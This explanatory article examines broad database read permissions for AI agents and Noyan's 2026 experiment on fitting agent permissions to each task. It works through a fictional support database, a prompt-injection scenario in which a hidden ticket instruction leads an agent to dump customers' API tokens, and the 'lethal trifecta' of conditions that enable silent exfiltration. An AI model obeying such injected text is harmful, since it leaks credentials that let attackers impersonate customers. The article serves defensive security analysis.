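# Broad database read rights in AI agents, and whether finer data permissions remove the excess

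## What "database read" gives an AI agent

The database read permission (`database_read`) lets an AI agent run read queries against a whole database. An agent that answers support tickets or compiles sales figures needs some of this access, but any one job uses only a small part of what the permission allows. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) fitted agents' permissions to each task and found that `database_read` accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that remained. Noyan proposes splitting it into narrower permissions. Whether that would help depends on what kind of excess there is to remove.

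### Agents, tools and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) lists the usual parts: the model, a system prompt that defines the agent's function, a memory of past interactions and a set of tools. A tool is software that the model can call, for instance to send an email or to query a database and return the result. When the agent receives a request, it picks the tools and data it expects to need, forms a plan and carries it out, sometimes without human supervision.

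Most tools need a credential, which is a password, token or certificate that another system accepts as proof of what the caller may do. An ordinary database checks the credential but has no information about the task, so the agent can read anything the credential allows, even when the original request was modest.

Those rights tend to be broad. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes the common practice, in which a company fixes an agent's credentials when it configures the agent and makes them wide enough for anything the role might require. The agent holds all of these credentials during every task, so it can still make network calls when it is only summarising documentation.

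### A support database

In this fictional example, a software company keeps its support records in a relational database, the common kind that stores data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual of the widely used database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A cell is the single value where a row meets a column.

The company's database has three tables. The `customers` table has one row per customer and 8 columns: customer number, name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth, plan and last four card digits. The `tickets` table has 5 columns: ticket number, customer number, status, subject and the customer's message. The `api_tokens` table has 4 columns: token number, customer number, token and date of issue. An API token is a secret string that a customer's own software uses to log in to the company's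 service, and anyone who has it can act as that customer.

A support worker asks the agent to summarise the open tickets of customer 4812 and to state the customer's plan. The agent writes two queries in SQL, the standard language for such databases:

```
SELECT customer_id, name, plan
FROM customers
WHERE customer_id = 4812;

SELECT ticket_id, customer_id, status, subject, message
FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = 4812 AND status = 'open';
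```

SELECT lists the columns to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the condition a row must meet. The first query returns 3 cells. Customer 4812 has five open tickets, so the second returns 25.

| Table | Rows | Columns | Cells open to the agent | Cells the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `customers` | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 3 |
| `tickets` | 40,000 | 5 | 200,000 | 25 |
| `api_tokens` | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0 |
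| Total | 50,500 | | 282,000 | 28 |

The task needs about one in 10,000 of the cells the agent can read. Counting cells is a crude measure, since a single live token could do more harm if misused than a thousand ticket subjects, but it gives a fair idea of how far the permission exceeds what the task needs.

A whole-database read grant doesn't limit the agent to those two queries. With the same credential, it could send `SELECT * FROM api_tokens;`. The asterisk selects every column, and without a `WHERE` clause the query selects every row, so the database would return all 500 tokens.

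PostgreSQL has a built-in role this broad, called `pg_read_all_data`. According to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, a user with this role can read all tables and views in every schema (a named group of tables), as if holding the SELECT right on each of them. The role does not override row-level security, which hides rows from a given user through rules inside the database, but these rules exist only where an administrator has written them. The same page advises administrators to grant such roles only where someone needs them. Administrators can instead choose much narrower grants. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, the SELECT right can cover a whole table or only specific columns.

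The database permission in Noyan's experiment is coarser than these mechanisms. Noyan defined 15 permissions, each matching a type of credential that a real company could issue, such as a database access certificate. Only one of the 15 concerns databases. In the experiment's fictional company, it covers an analytics warehouse that includes a copy of the sales system's customer records. An agent with this permission could read those records even without permission to read the sales system.

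### Why read-only access still exposes data

The principle at stake is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason was that it limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

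A read-only grant protects data from damage, so it can look like least privilege already. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that a read-only transaction (a group of commands that the database handles as one unit) disallows. They include commands that add, change or delete rows in permanent tables, create or drop tables, and grant or revoke rights. An agent working under these limits cannot wipe the `tickets` table by mistake. The list does not include SELECT, the command that reads data, so these limits do not reduce what the agent can read.

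Saltzer and Schroeder treated the unauthorised release of information and its unauthorised modification as separate kinds of violation, and read-only access addresses only modification. Noyan similarly argues that reading mainly creates a risk of exfiltration, which is data leaving the organisation, while writing lets attackers keep their access or impersonate someone. The `api_tokens` table weakens this distinction, because an intruder who has only read a token can then log in as the customer and change things. Disclosure is also harder to undo than modification. The company can restore a deleted table from a backup and replace a leaked token, but it cannot change a customer's date of birth after a leak.

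The agent does not need to read the tokens to summarise tickets, but an attacker may trick it into doing so. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and does not reliably distinguish them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the data that the agent treats as instructions. Suppose customer 4812 is an attacker who has added a line to an ordinary billing complaint telling the assistant to look up everything in `api_tokens` and include it in the reply. The agent reads the complaint because the task requires it. If it then follows that instruction, it sends a query that its credential permits, and the database returns the tokens as it would for any legitimate request. Wu and colleagues observe more generally that designers often give agents unrestrained access to data and tools, which a malicious file or third-party tool can exploit to read sensitive data.

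Noyan uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that let an injection steal data silently: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the support database, one read permission meets the first two conditions, because the tokens and the attacker's message are in the same database. If the agent can also email its reply to the customer, the third is met.

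Data can also leak without an attacker. Natural language is imprecise, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a model may collect data the task doesn't need. An agent asked for a customer's plan might fetch the customer's entire row. The date of birth and card digits are then in its context and may appear in its summary.

### Wrong grants and over-wide grants

Over-permission is any access an agent has but does not need for its current task. It can arise in two ways, which require different fixes.

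Suppose the support worker asks instead for a short notice that the office will close on Monday. Writing the notice requires no data from the database. If the agent still has database read, that permission is a wrong grant, meaning one the task does not need at all. All 282,000 cells are then excess. Withholding the permission removes the excess, and the agent can still write the notice.

The agent does need to read the database to produce the summary for customer 4812. The grant is over-wide, meaning that the task needs the permission but the permission covers more data than the task uses, in this case 281,972 more cells. Withholding the permission would cause an under-grant, where a task doesn't get a permission it needs and so either fails or the agent has to ask for it.

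The wrong grant and the over-wide grant expose almost the same amount of data, so they are easy to confuse. Better judgement about which tasks need the database would eliminate the wrong grant but not the over-wide one, because the summary does need the database and the only available permission opens every table. Narrower permissions reduce an over-wide grant, provided that something picks the right ones for each task. They help less with a wrong grant, because a system that mistakenly concludes that the closing notice requires customer data will still give access to data the notice doesn't need, though less of it.

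The line between a wrong grant and an over-wide one also depends on the list of permissions. If each table has its own read permission, the summary task needs two of the three, and access to `api_tokens` becomes a wrong grant instead of part of an over-wide one. The number of unneeded permissions therefore depends on how finely the list divides the data. If the list has a single permission for the database, that number is zero for the summary task, even though nearly the whole database is exposed.

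### Why teams grant broadly

Teams that give an agent access to the whole database usually have reasons. A conventional program runs queries that a developer wrote in advance, so an administrator can read them and grant access to only the columns they use. An agent writes its own queries after the request comes in. Wu and colleagues argue that this defeats permissions fixed at installation, which work only if somebody knows beforehand what data the software will use. They add that an agent can use a tool or a piece of data only if it is aware of it, which pushes designers towards exposing everything.

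The access an agent needs also grows as it works. Noyan describes an agent investigating a production fault. At first it seems to need only the issue tracker, but it finds from the ticket that it must inspect the source code, and then that it must run code to reproduce the bug. The same could happen in the support database if one of the five open tickets referred back to a closed one from last spring. Whoever sets the permissions must either let such tasks break or grant extra access at the start in case a task needs it.

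An under-grant is also noticed sooner, because it immediately causes a failed task or a request for more access, while an over-grant is noticed only if something goes wrong. Asking a person to approve each access would avoid both mistakes in principle, but Wu and colleagues object that an agent may need several pieces of data for a single request, and that constant prompts wear people out and defeat the purpose of automation. In their study, which gave data-sharing scenarios to 205 participants, people commonly granted too much or too little. However, the participants were imagining a personal assistant, and a database administrator might do better.

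Broad read access is attractive partly because it is convenient. According to boringSQL, an independent blog, a single grant of `pg_read_all_data` replaces a separate set of grants for every schema and automatically covers tables that developers create later. It also applies to every database that one PostgreSQL server manages (the cluster). If an administrator had made this grant before the `api_tokens` table existed, the agent would have been able to read the tokens as soon as the table was created, without anyone deciding that it should.

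Companies also give agents broad access out of habit. They have long set human employees' access by role because, as Noyan observes, working out what each person needed for each task was infeasible, and they carried this practice over to agents. Noyan argues for changing it because an agent's task, unlike most of an employee's work, arrives as written text, which another program can read before issuing any credentials.

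## What remains after permissions are fitted to the task

Noyan tested this idea in one experiment, reported in two papers from 2026. The first paper set up a fictional company and 600 written tasks, each labeled with the permissions it needs. For the second, Noyan trained a program to predict those permissions from the text of the task. The program removed most of the access that tasks did not need, but it also withheld a necessary permission from about one task in five. `database_read` accounts for 34% of the remaining excess, but that figure is based on only six grants and excludes every task that needed some of the database and received all of it.

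### The tasks and their labels

The company, TechCorp, sells software by subscription and has six departments: Engineering, Data and Analytics, Security, Customer Success, Finance, and Legal and Compliance. A policy document describes each department's tools, usual work and correspondence with outsiders. Noyan had a language model use this policy to write tasks that employees might give an agent. To make the tasks resemble real office messages, Noyan varied the tone, allowed occasional typos and included situations such as a production incident or an end-of-quarter rush. Engineering has 150 of the 600 tasks, Customer Success 120, Legal and Compliance 60, and the other three departments 90 each.

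A language model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of permissions, so it could not phrase a task to suit a label. It then labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions needed to complete it. A task typically needs two to four of the 15 permissions.

Each permission has a severity weight of 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on its risk. The four 3-point permissions are `database_read`, `email_send_external` (sending email outside the company), `http_request` (calling web addresses) and `pull_request_create` (proposing a change to the company's code). Eight permissions, including `export_file`, have a weight of 2 points, and three, including `file_read_uploaded`, have a weight of 1. An agent that holds all 15 permissions has a total of 31 points (12 + 16 + 3).

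Every later result depends on the labels being correct, so one expert reviewer checked them by labelling a random sample of 60 tasks without seeing the model's answers. This gave 688 yes-or-no decisions, because Noyan counted only permissions that the task's department may hold. The reviewer and the model disagreed on 20 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.917. The reviewer then reviewed the disagreements alongside the model's reasons and found the human label wrong in 10, the model's label wrong in 8 and neither wrong in 2. After these corrections, kappa rose to 0.967.

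The agreement is good, but it comes from one person, who also settled their own disagreements with the model. Noyan acknowledges this and says a second, independent labeller would be the most direct improvement. Nobody reviewed the other 540 tasks.

Labellers can also agree on a label that is wrong, since a task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such tasks in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its office data, had several minimal sets, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations. TechCorp has at least one potential case, because its database warehouse holds a copy of the sales records. Noyan settled it with a policy that agents should query the copy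 with `database_read` rather than use the sales system's own permission. A company with the opposite rule would need fewer database grants for the same work.

### The role ceiling and the classifier

Noyan's system relies mainly on two layers. One is the role ceiling, a fixed list of all the permissions a department's agents may ever hold, regardless of the task. An Engineering agent asked to summarise one page of the internal knowledge base needs only one permission, `confluence_read`, but its ceiling allows twelve others.

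Noyan partly fitted the ceilings to the tasks. In the first version of the dataset, 46 tasks needed a permission beyond their department's ceiling, most of them for work that the department could plausibly do. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy elsewhere and regenerated the tasks, which left only a handful of such conflicts. A company that never revised its ceilings would probably block more legitimate work.

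The second layer is the classifier, a program that estimates from a task's text which permissions the task needs. Noyan built it on RoBERTa-large, a language model that is small by current standards, with 355 million parameters, and trained it on 500 of the tasks, keeping the other 100 for testing. The classifier gives each of the 15 permissions a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants those that reach a threshold.

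Noyan's recommended configuration requires higher confidence for riskier permissions, with thresholds of 0.8 for a 3-point permission, 0.6 for a 2-point permission and 0.4 for a 1-point permission. A confidence of 0.7 is therefore enough for `export_file` but too low for `database_read`. The agent receives only the permissions that both the classifier and the role ceiling allow. A third layer of rules against risky combinations changed nothing at these settings.

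The agent has no part in deciding its permissions, so a compromised agent cannot argue for more access. However, Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker alters the task description. All 600 tasks are legitimate requests, so the results only show how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. The experiment compares the permissions granted with those in the labels, without running any agents.

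### How the experiment scores excess

Noyan's main measure of residual over-permission adds up the severity weights of the permissions that a task received and did not need. For one task, the severity-weighted excess is

E = Σ w × g × (1 − n)

where the sum runs over the 15 permissions. The weight w is 3, 2 or 1. The value g is 1 if the system granted the permission and 0 if it did not, and n is 1 if the label lists the permission as needed and 0 if it does not. Noyan averages E over the 100 test tasks and calls the result the severity-weighted delta.

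Suppose a Finance employee uploads a contract and asks the agent for its main terms. The agent needs only `file_read_uploaded`, but the classifier also grants `export_file` and `database_read`.

| Permission | Weight (w) | Granted (g) | Needed (n) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file_read_uploaded` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `export_file` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `database_read` | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The other twelve | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
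| Total | | | | 5 |

Finance's role ceiling is worth 19 points, so an agent granted every permission in it would have an excess of 18 on this task. An agent with all 15 permissions would have an excess of 30. If the classifier had wrongly withheld `file_read_uploaded`, the excess would still be 5, even though the agent could not open the contract. Noyan therefore reports separately how many tasks had an under-grant.

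A second measure, attack-surface elimination, is the share of points that a layer removes from an agent that starts with all 15 permissions, worth 31 points in total. It doesn't distinguish needed permissions from unneeded ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100% even though it would fail every task.

### How much the two layers removed

The table gives results on the 100 test tasks at the recommended thresholds. The points granted are calculated as 31 minus the average that Noyan reports as removed.

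| Arrangement | Points granted per task | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling alone | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

In ordinary use, the role ceiling adds very little once the classifier is in place. Only two tasks lost anything the classifier had granted, and both needed what they lost. The ceiling removed none of the classifier's wrong grants, because the department was allowed to hold every one of those permissions. It remains useful as a limit if somebody tricks or bypasses the classifier.

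Even a perfect classifier could not remove the whole permission surface, because tasks need some permissions. The classifier alone granted 4.89 points per task, of which 0.53 were excess and 4.36 were necessary. A perfect classifier would grant those 4.36 points plus the permissions missing from 21 of the tasks, which are worth at least a point each, so it could remove at most about 85% of the surface. The 84.4% reduction is already close to that limit, partly because it includes permissions that should not have been withheld. The 0.53 excess points are a better measure of how much unneeded access is left.

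*PRISM* (2026) reports a result of similar size from a different design. Its system assigns the agent a role based only on the task description, and each role has a reduced set of tools. This cut the blast radius, the range of damage a compromised agent could do, from 100% to 15.9%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The closeness to Noyan's figures may be a coincidence, because the measures differ and agents can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. The result still suggests that, outside TechCorp too, choosing tools from the task's text can remove a large share of an agent's access.

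Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using such a system in a real company: the system had to under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a macro-precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of a permission's grants that were correct. Macro-precision is the average of that share over the permissions, so a rare permission counts as much as a common one. Noyan tried six sets of thresholds on each of two models, RoBERTa-large and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that received six worked examples in place of training. None of the twelve combinations met the standard. The table shows five of them, with thresholds listed from the highest-risk permissions to the lowest.

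| Model | Thresholds | Excess per task | Tasks with an under-grant | Macro-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

The recommended configuration meets the precision requirement but far exceeds the limit on under-grants. Loosening the thresholds reduces under-grants, but the excess nearly doubles before they fall even to 16%. The 0.53 points therefore depend on how many failed tasks a company will tolerate, and a company that needed more tasks to succeed would have to accept more unneeded access.

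A company could avoid the failures by running the system in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which logs unexpected uses of a permission without blocking them. But the agent then keeps every permission its role allows. The 84.4% reduction happens only when the system enforces its decisions, and by Noyan's own standard it isn't ready to do that.

### Six grants behind the 34%

Noyan reports that, at the recommended thresholds, `database_read` made up 25% of all wrong grants and 34% of the severity-weighted excess. Together, `database_read` and `email_send_external` made up 51% of the weighted excess. Noyan gives these results as percentages, but the underlying counts can be calculated.

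An average of 0.53 points over 100 tasks is 53 points in total. The database permission accounts for 34% of them, or 18 points, which is six wrong grants at 3 points each. If those six are 25% of all wrong grants, there were 24. The database and external email permissions together account for 51% of the weighted excess, or 27 points, which leaves 9 points, or three grants, for external email. These are the only whole numbers that fit the rounded percentages.

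| Permission | Wrong grants | Share of wrong grants | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `database_read` | 6 | 25% | 18 | 34% |
| `email_send_external` | 3 | 12.5% | 9 | 17% |
| All others | 15 | 62.5% | 26 | 49% |
| Total | 24 | 100% | 53 | 100% |

The database's share rises from 25% to 34% entirely because of the severity weights. A wrong grant for the database counts 3 points, while the average wrong grant counts about 2.2 (53 ÷ 24), and 25% × 3 ÷ 2.2 is 34%.

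The weights are a reasonable judgement, but Noyan did not derive them from any measurement of harm. They also treat all databases alike, so a wrong grant to a database full of API tokens counts 3 points, the same as one to a database of product descriptions.

The estimate of the database's share is uncertain because it rests on only six wrong database grants. If the 24 wrong grants are a random sample of the mistakes this classifier would make on such tasks, the exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 47% for the database's share of them. If the average weight of the other wrong grants is unchanged, that range corresponds to about 14% to 57% of the weighted excess. Two more wrong database grants would have raised the database's share of the weighted excess from 34% to 41%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 26%. The real uncertainty is probably larger,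 because one misleading task can cause several wrong grants. Noyan also compared the thresholds on the same 100 tasks that supply the results, and used a single training run.

The percentages make `database_read`'s first place in the ranking look more secure than it is. According to Noyan, `database_read`, `email_read` and `confluence_read` together made up 58% of the wrong grants, or 14 of the 24. `database_read` accounts for six of these, and the other two share eight. At least one of those two therefore has four or more, so `database_read` leads by at most two grants. Its lead in points is more secure because it has the highest weight and the other two have lower weights.

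Some of the 24 wrong grants may have been correct. In the sample of 60 tasks, the error rates that Noyan reports after review imply that seven of the model's eight labelling errors were omissions, where the label left out a permission the task needed. At the same rate, the 100 test tasks would contain about 12 omissions, half the number of wrong grants. If the classifier grants a permission that the label omitted, the experiment counts a correct decision as a wrong grant. The classifier learned from labels with the same fault, so it may well have repeated many of the omissions, and nobody knows whether any of them involved the database. Still, just two or three labelling errors on `database_read` would noticeably change its share of the wrong grants.

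The 34% is also a share of a small remainder. The six wrong grants add 18 points over 100 tasks, or 0.18 points per task. That is about 0.6% of the 31 points that an agent with every permission holds. Eliminating all six would increase the reduction in surface from 84.4% to 84.9%.

A security team may find the plain count more useful than either percentage. Six tasks in 100 received a credential for the whole warehouse when they had no use for it. At that rate, a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would issue about 60 unneeded credentials daily, and an attacker needs only one of those 60 tasks to read a malicious message. This exposure is still far smaller than under the role ceiling, where every task in a department allowed to use the database holds the credential all the time.

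### Over-wide grants score zero

All of these figures count wrong grants. The experiment gives no points for an over-wide grant.

In the support database, the summary for customer 4812 requires `database_read`, so g and n are both 1 and the excess is 3 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though the task doesn't need 281,972 of the cells. If the agent that writes the closing notice gets the same permission without needing it, only 28 more unneeded cells are exposed, but the excess is 3 points, the highest score a single permission can produce.

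The formula does this because it treats a permission as a single unit that a task either needs or does not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which least privilege has to hold. The first is the set of tools the agent can use. Others are the arguments of each call, such as the query or the recipient, and the amount of data returned to the model. Noyan's score covers only the first level, so it does not distinguish an agent that reads one row from an agent that copies the whole warehouse, provided both tasks needed the database.

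How much this omission matters depends on how many tasks need the database. Neither of Noyan's papers gives that number, although anyone can count it from the labels Noyan has released. In a test of stricter combination rules, Noyan found six test tasks, all in Data and Analytics or Finance, for which the classifier had correctly granted `database_read` together with web requests or external email. At least six test tasks therefore needed the database, as many as received it by mistake. The full number is probably higher, because this count excludes tasks that read the database but send nothing outside. The agents for the six tasks Noyan found could also send data out of the company, which makes an over-wide grant more dangerous.

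If the experiment had counted 3 points for each overly broad database grant, as it does for each wrong one, those six tasks alone would have added 18 points and doubled the database's total. Eighteen such tasks would have added 54 points, more than the entire excess Noyan measured. Three points would be too many for a task that uses much of the warehouse, such as a company-wide sales report, and about right for a task that looks up a single customer.

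## Whether coarseness is the cause, and splitting by sensitivity

Noyan blames most of the remaining errors on the list of permissions rather than the classifier. A permission such as `database_read` covers both harmless and dangerous reads, and Noyan argues that no classifier can separate them when it can only grant or refuse the whole permission. Noyan therefore sees no benefit in improving the classifier once macro-precision passes about 0.89, and recommends splitting `database_read` instead.

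Over-wide grants would fit the diagnosis that coarse permissions cause the errors, but they score no points in the experiment, so Noyan argues from other results. A few permissions account for most of the excess, a fixed rule for external email improved every measure of accuracy, and rules against risky combinations blocked many legitimate tasks. None of these results is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

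### Why a few permissions dominate the excess

`database_read` accounts for 34% of the excess, all of it from wrong grants, which are mistakes about what a task needs. Splitting the permission by sensitivity would make those mistakes less serious but would not prevent them.

Coarseness could cause wrong grants indirectly. The classifier has to learn one permission from tasks as different as a company-wide sales report and a single customer's record, and it might recognise two narrower permissions more easily. However, Noyan found that permissions with few examples caused the most classification failures, and splitting `database_read` would divide its examples between two permissions.

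Wrong grants may be concentrated in `database_read` only because tasks often need the database. A classifier that grants a permission often will make several wrong grants even if its error rate is low. Noyan does not describe the six tasks that wrongly received `database_read`, but has published the classifier's confidence for every test task, so anyone could read the six and look for a common cause.

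The experiment also gives little reason to think the classifier has reached its limit. RoBERTa-base, which has about a third as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, had considerably lower macro-precision at every threshold setting. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies left 0.95 points of excess per task and under-granted on 43% of tasks, compared with 0.63 points and 21% for RoBERTa-large at the settings Noyan chose for the comparison. Noyan did not test whether more training data would also improve the results, though training took only about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. If a model trained on several thousand tasks instead of 500 made the same six mistakes, the case that coarseness is the cause would be much stronger.

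Under-grants are even harder to attribute to one broad permission. Noyan reports that they are spread almost evenly across 12 of the 15 permissions. They are also the main reason the system falls short of Noyan's standard for real use, so splitting `database_read` would do little to fix that problem.

### The email allowlist

Noyan also replaced the classifier's decisions about `email_send_external` with an allowlist, a fixed list of what the system permits. Macro-precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and under-grants fell from 21% to 18% of tasks. No other change in the experiment improved both measures.

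Noyan calls this arrangement hypothetical and does not describe what the allowlist contains. The size of the gain suggests that the allowlist made no mistakes. If a change in one permission out of 15 raises macro-precision by 0.025, the precision for that permission has risen by 0.025 × 15 = 0.375. The classifier wrongly granted external email three times. If it also granted it correctly five times, its precision for that permission was 5/8, or 0.625, and a rise of 0.375 brings it to 1. The fall in under-grants is also consistent with this, since it corresponds to three tasks that needed external email and previously did not get it.

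Replacing the classifier with something that is always right would improve the results for any permission, coarse or fine. The gain therefore shows that the classifier made mistakes about external email, but not why. The test also didn't split the email permission and changed only how the system decided whether to grant it.

A real allowlist of approved recipients would be a narrower permission, because the agent could email the company's auditor but not a stranger. It would improve the score less, because the score depends on whether the task needs to send external email at all, which cannot be determined from a list of addresses. Even Noyan's idealised version leaves under-grants well above the standard's limit.

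### Rules against risky combinations

The last of the three arguments concerns the system's third layer, a set of rules that prevent an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions together. Noyan wrote three rules by hand from TechCorp's policy.

| Pair of permissions | Permission removed | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| `database_read` and `http_request` | `http_request` | Data and Analytics |
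| `database_read` and `email_send_external` | `email_send_external` | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
| `file_read_uploaded` and `http_request` | `http_request` | None |

The rules target the lethal trifecta. Each one lets the agent keep its access to data but removes a means of sending that data out. The exemptions cover work the policy allows, such as analysts fetching outside figures for a report or Finance writing to auditors.

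The system applies the rules after the role ceiling and the classifier have produced a set of permissions. If the agent's department is not exempt from a rule and the set contains both permissions in the rule's pair, the system removes the one that allows external communication. Noyan also limited each rule to data classed as Confidential or Restricted, the top two of four sensitivity levels. However, Noyan lacked reliable sensitivity labels and treated all data as Restricted, so this condition was always met.

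Adding the rules after the RoBERTa-large classifier did not change the 84.4% reduction in attack surface, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair to a department that was not exempt. This was true at all six threshold settings. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rules took effect at three of the six settings. At the loosest setting, they removed a permission from four tasks, three of which needed it.

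When Noyan removed the exemptions from the two database rules, the rules took effect on seven of the 100 test tasks and were wrong on six of those. Under-grants rose from 23% to 28%, while the reduction in attack surface improved only from 84.4% to 85.0%.

If someone bypasses the classifier, the agent receives everything in its department's role ceiling, and the rules have more to do.

| Department | Points in the ceiling | Points after the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
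|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 (22.2%) |

In the three departments shown, the agent loses `http_request`, which is worth 3 points. The ceilings of the other three departments contain no forbidden pair, so the rules don't reduce them or block anything. The rule on databases and external email has no effect, because every department that may hold both permissions is exempt from it.

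### Why splitting the permission would not free the blocked tasks

Noyan attributes all 57 blocked tasks to the coarseness of `database_read` and `file_read_uploaded`. Yet most of these tasks involve neither reading the database nor opening an uploaded file. For example, a Security employee might ask the agent to fetch a public notice about a software flaw. The agent needs only `http_request`, but the Security ceiling also contains `database_read`, so the system removes `http_request` and the task fails. Noyan reports that 56 of the 57 tasks never use both permissions in the pair that blocks them.

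Splitting `database_read` would not help the Security employee. If any Security task needs sensitive records, the department's ceiling must include the permission to read them. A rule against combining that permission with web requests would then block the same tasks as before.

Even if Security held only a harmless version of `database_read`, the rule on uploaded files would still remove `http_request`, because every department's ceiling includes `file_read_uploaded`. That rule already causes all 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics. Splitting `database_read` alone would therefore unblock none of the 57 tasks.

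Noyan describes a remedy that applies the rules while the agent works and needs no new permissions. The agent would start with both permissions, and the system would block the second only if the agent tried to use it after the first. The Security agent could then fetch its notice, because it never reads the database. In principle this would unblock 56 tasks. The remaining task needs both permissions and would still fail unless the company made an exception.

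Noyan did not evaluate this mode, because doing so requires a live agent and a record of its actions. The mode also gives up some protection, because the agent holds both credentials throughout the task and an attacker who gets past the monitor can use them. A prompt injection could also make the agent read the database before it sends a legitimate web request. The system would then block the request, so the data would not leave by that route, but the task would fail.

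### Evidence from attacks on whole-tool permissions

Experiments with attacks give better support for the general idea that permissions are too coarse. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) studied attacks that change the details of a tool call but not the choice of tool. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill, and a malicious message might supply a different account number. The agent still calls the payment tool, so a permission for the whole tool allows the payment.

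Li and colleagues tested increasingly detailed permissions on 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. A permission for the tool alone let through about 89% of the unauthorised calls. They then also required sensitive values to come from a source the user had named, the call to come at the right stage of the task, and the agent to stay within a set number of uses. With all these requirements, about 6% of unauthorised calls got through on one benchmark and none on the other. The system refused no legitimate calls at any level of detail.

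The size of that improvement depends partly on the choice of test cases. The limits on stage and number of uses stopped 226 of the 285 calls, and Li and colleagues had added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that repeated a used-up permission. Another of their tests avoids this problem by removing only the checks on sensitive values from the full system, which raised the success rate of attacks on one model from 5.1% to 24.0%.

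Permission to use a whole tool can therefore be too broad and leave a serious vulnerability, even when the task needs that tool. But Li and colleagues studied actions such as payments, not database reads. Their system compares the details of each call with the user's request and does not sort data by sensitivity. Their results therefore support finer permissions in general more than they support Noyan's proposed split.

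### Low- and high-sensitivity variants

Noyan suggests replacing `database_read` with `database_read:low_sensitivity` and `database_read:high_sensitivity`. The proposal does not define what each would cover, beyond a plan to relabel tasks by whether they involve personal data. In one simple design, the low variant would allow reading only columns without personal data or secrets, and the high variant would allow reading the whole database, as `database_read` does now.

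In the support database, the low variant could cover the customer number and plan in `customers` and every column of `tickets` except the message. That is 180,000 of the 282,000 cells. An agent could count the open tickets on each plan with these columns alone. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in a ticket's subject line, the agent might still follow it, but the database would not return any tokens or dates of birth.

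Splitting by sensitivity would not reduce what the agent can read when it writes the summary for customer 4812. The summary requires the customer's messages, which may contain personal details, so the agent would need the high variant and could again read all 282,000 cells. The high variant groups this customer's messages with every other customer's address and all 500 tokens because they are all sensitive. Separating them requires dividing the data another way, such as with the row and column rules that databases already support.

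The split could make the combination rules more precise. Finance is exempt from the rule on external email because it writes to auditors, so a Finance agent may read the whole warehouse and also send email outside the company. With two variants, the company could limit the exemption to low-sensitivity data. The agent could email monthly totals to an auditor, but if a task also needed customers' bank details, a person would have to send the message. This would reduce exposure among the tasks that read the database and communicate with outsiders if many of them don't need sensitive data, but Noyan does not report how many don't.

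### How the measured excess could rise

Nobody has tested the split, but Noyan's scoring method can be applied to possible outcomes. The 24 wrong grants add up to 53 points, and the six for the database account for 18 of those points. In the hypothetical results below, a wrong grant of the high-sensitivity variant still counts 3 points, a wrong grant of the low-sensitivity variant counts 1, and nothing else changes.

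| Hypothetical outcome | Database points | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| All six wrong grants become low-sensitivity | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Three become low-sensitivity and three high | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Three become low and three high, and three other tasks that need only the low variant also get the high one | 21 | 35 | 56 |

In general, if k of the six wrong grants become low-sensitivity and m tasks that need only the low variant also receive the high one, the total is

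53 − 2k + 3m

Each wrong grant that becomes low-sensitivity saves 2 points, and each unnecessary high-sensitivity grant adds 3.

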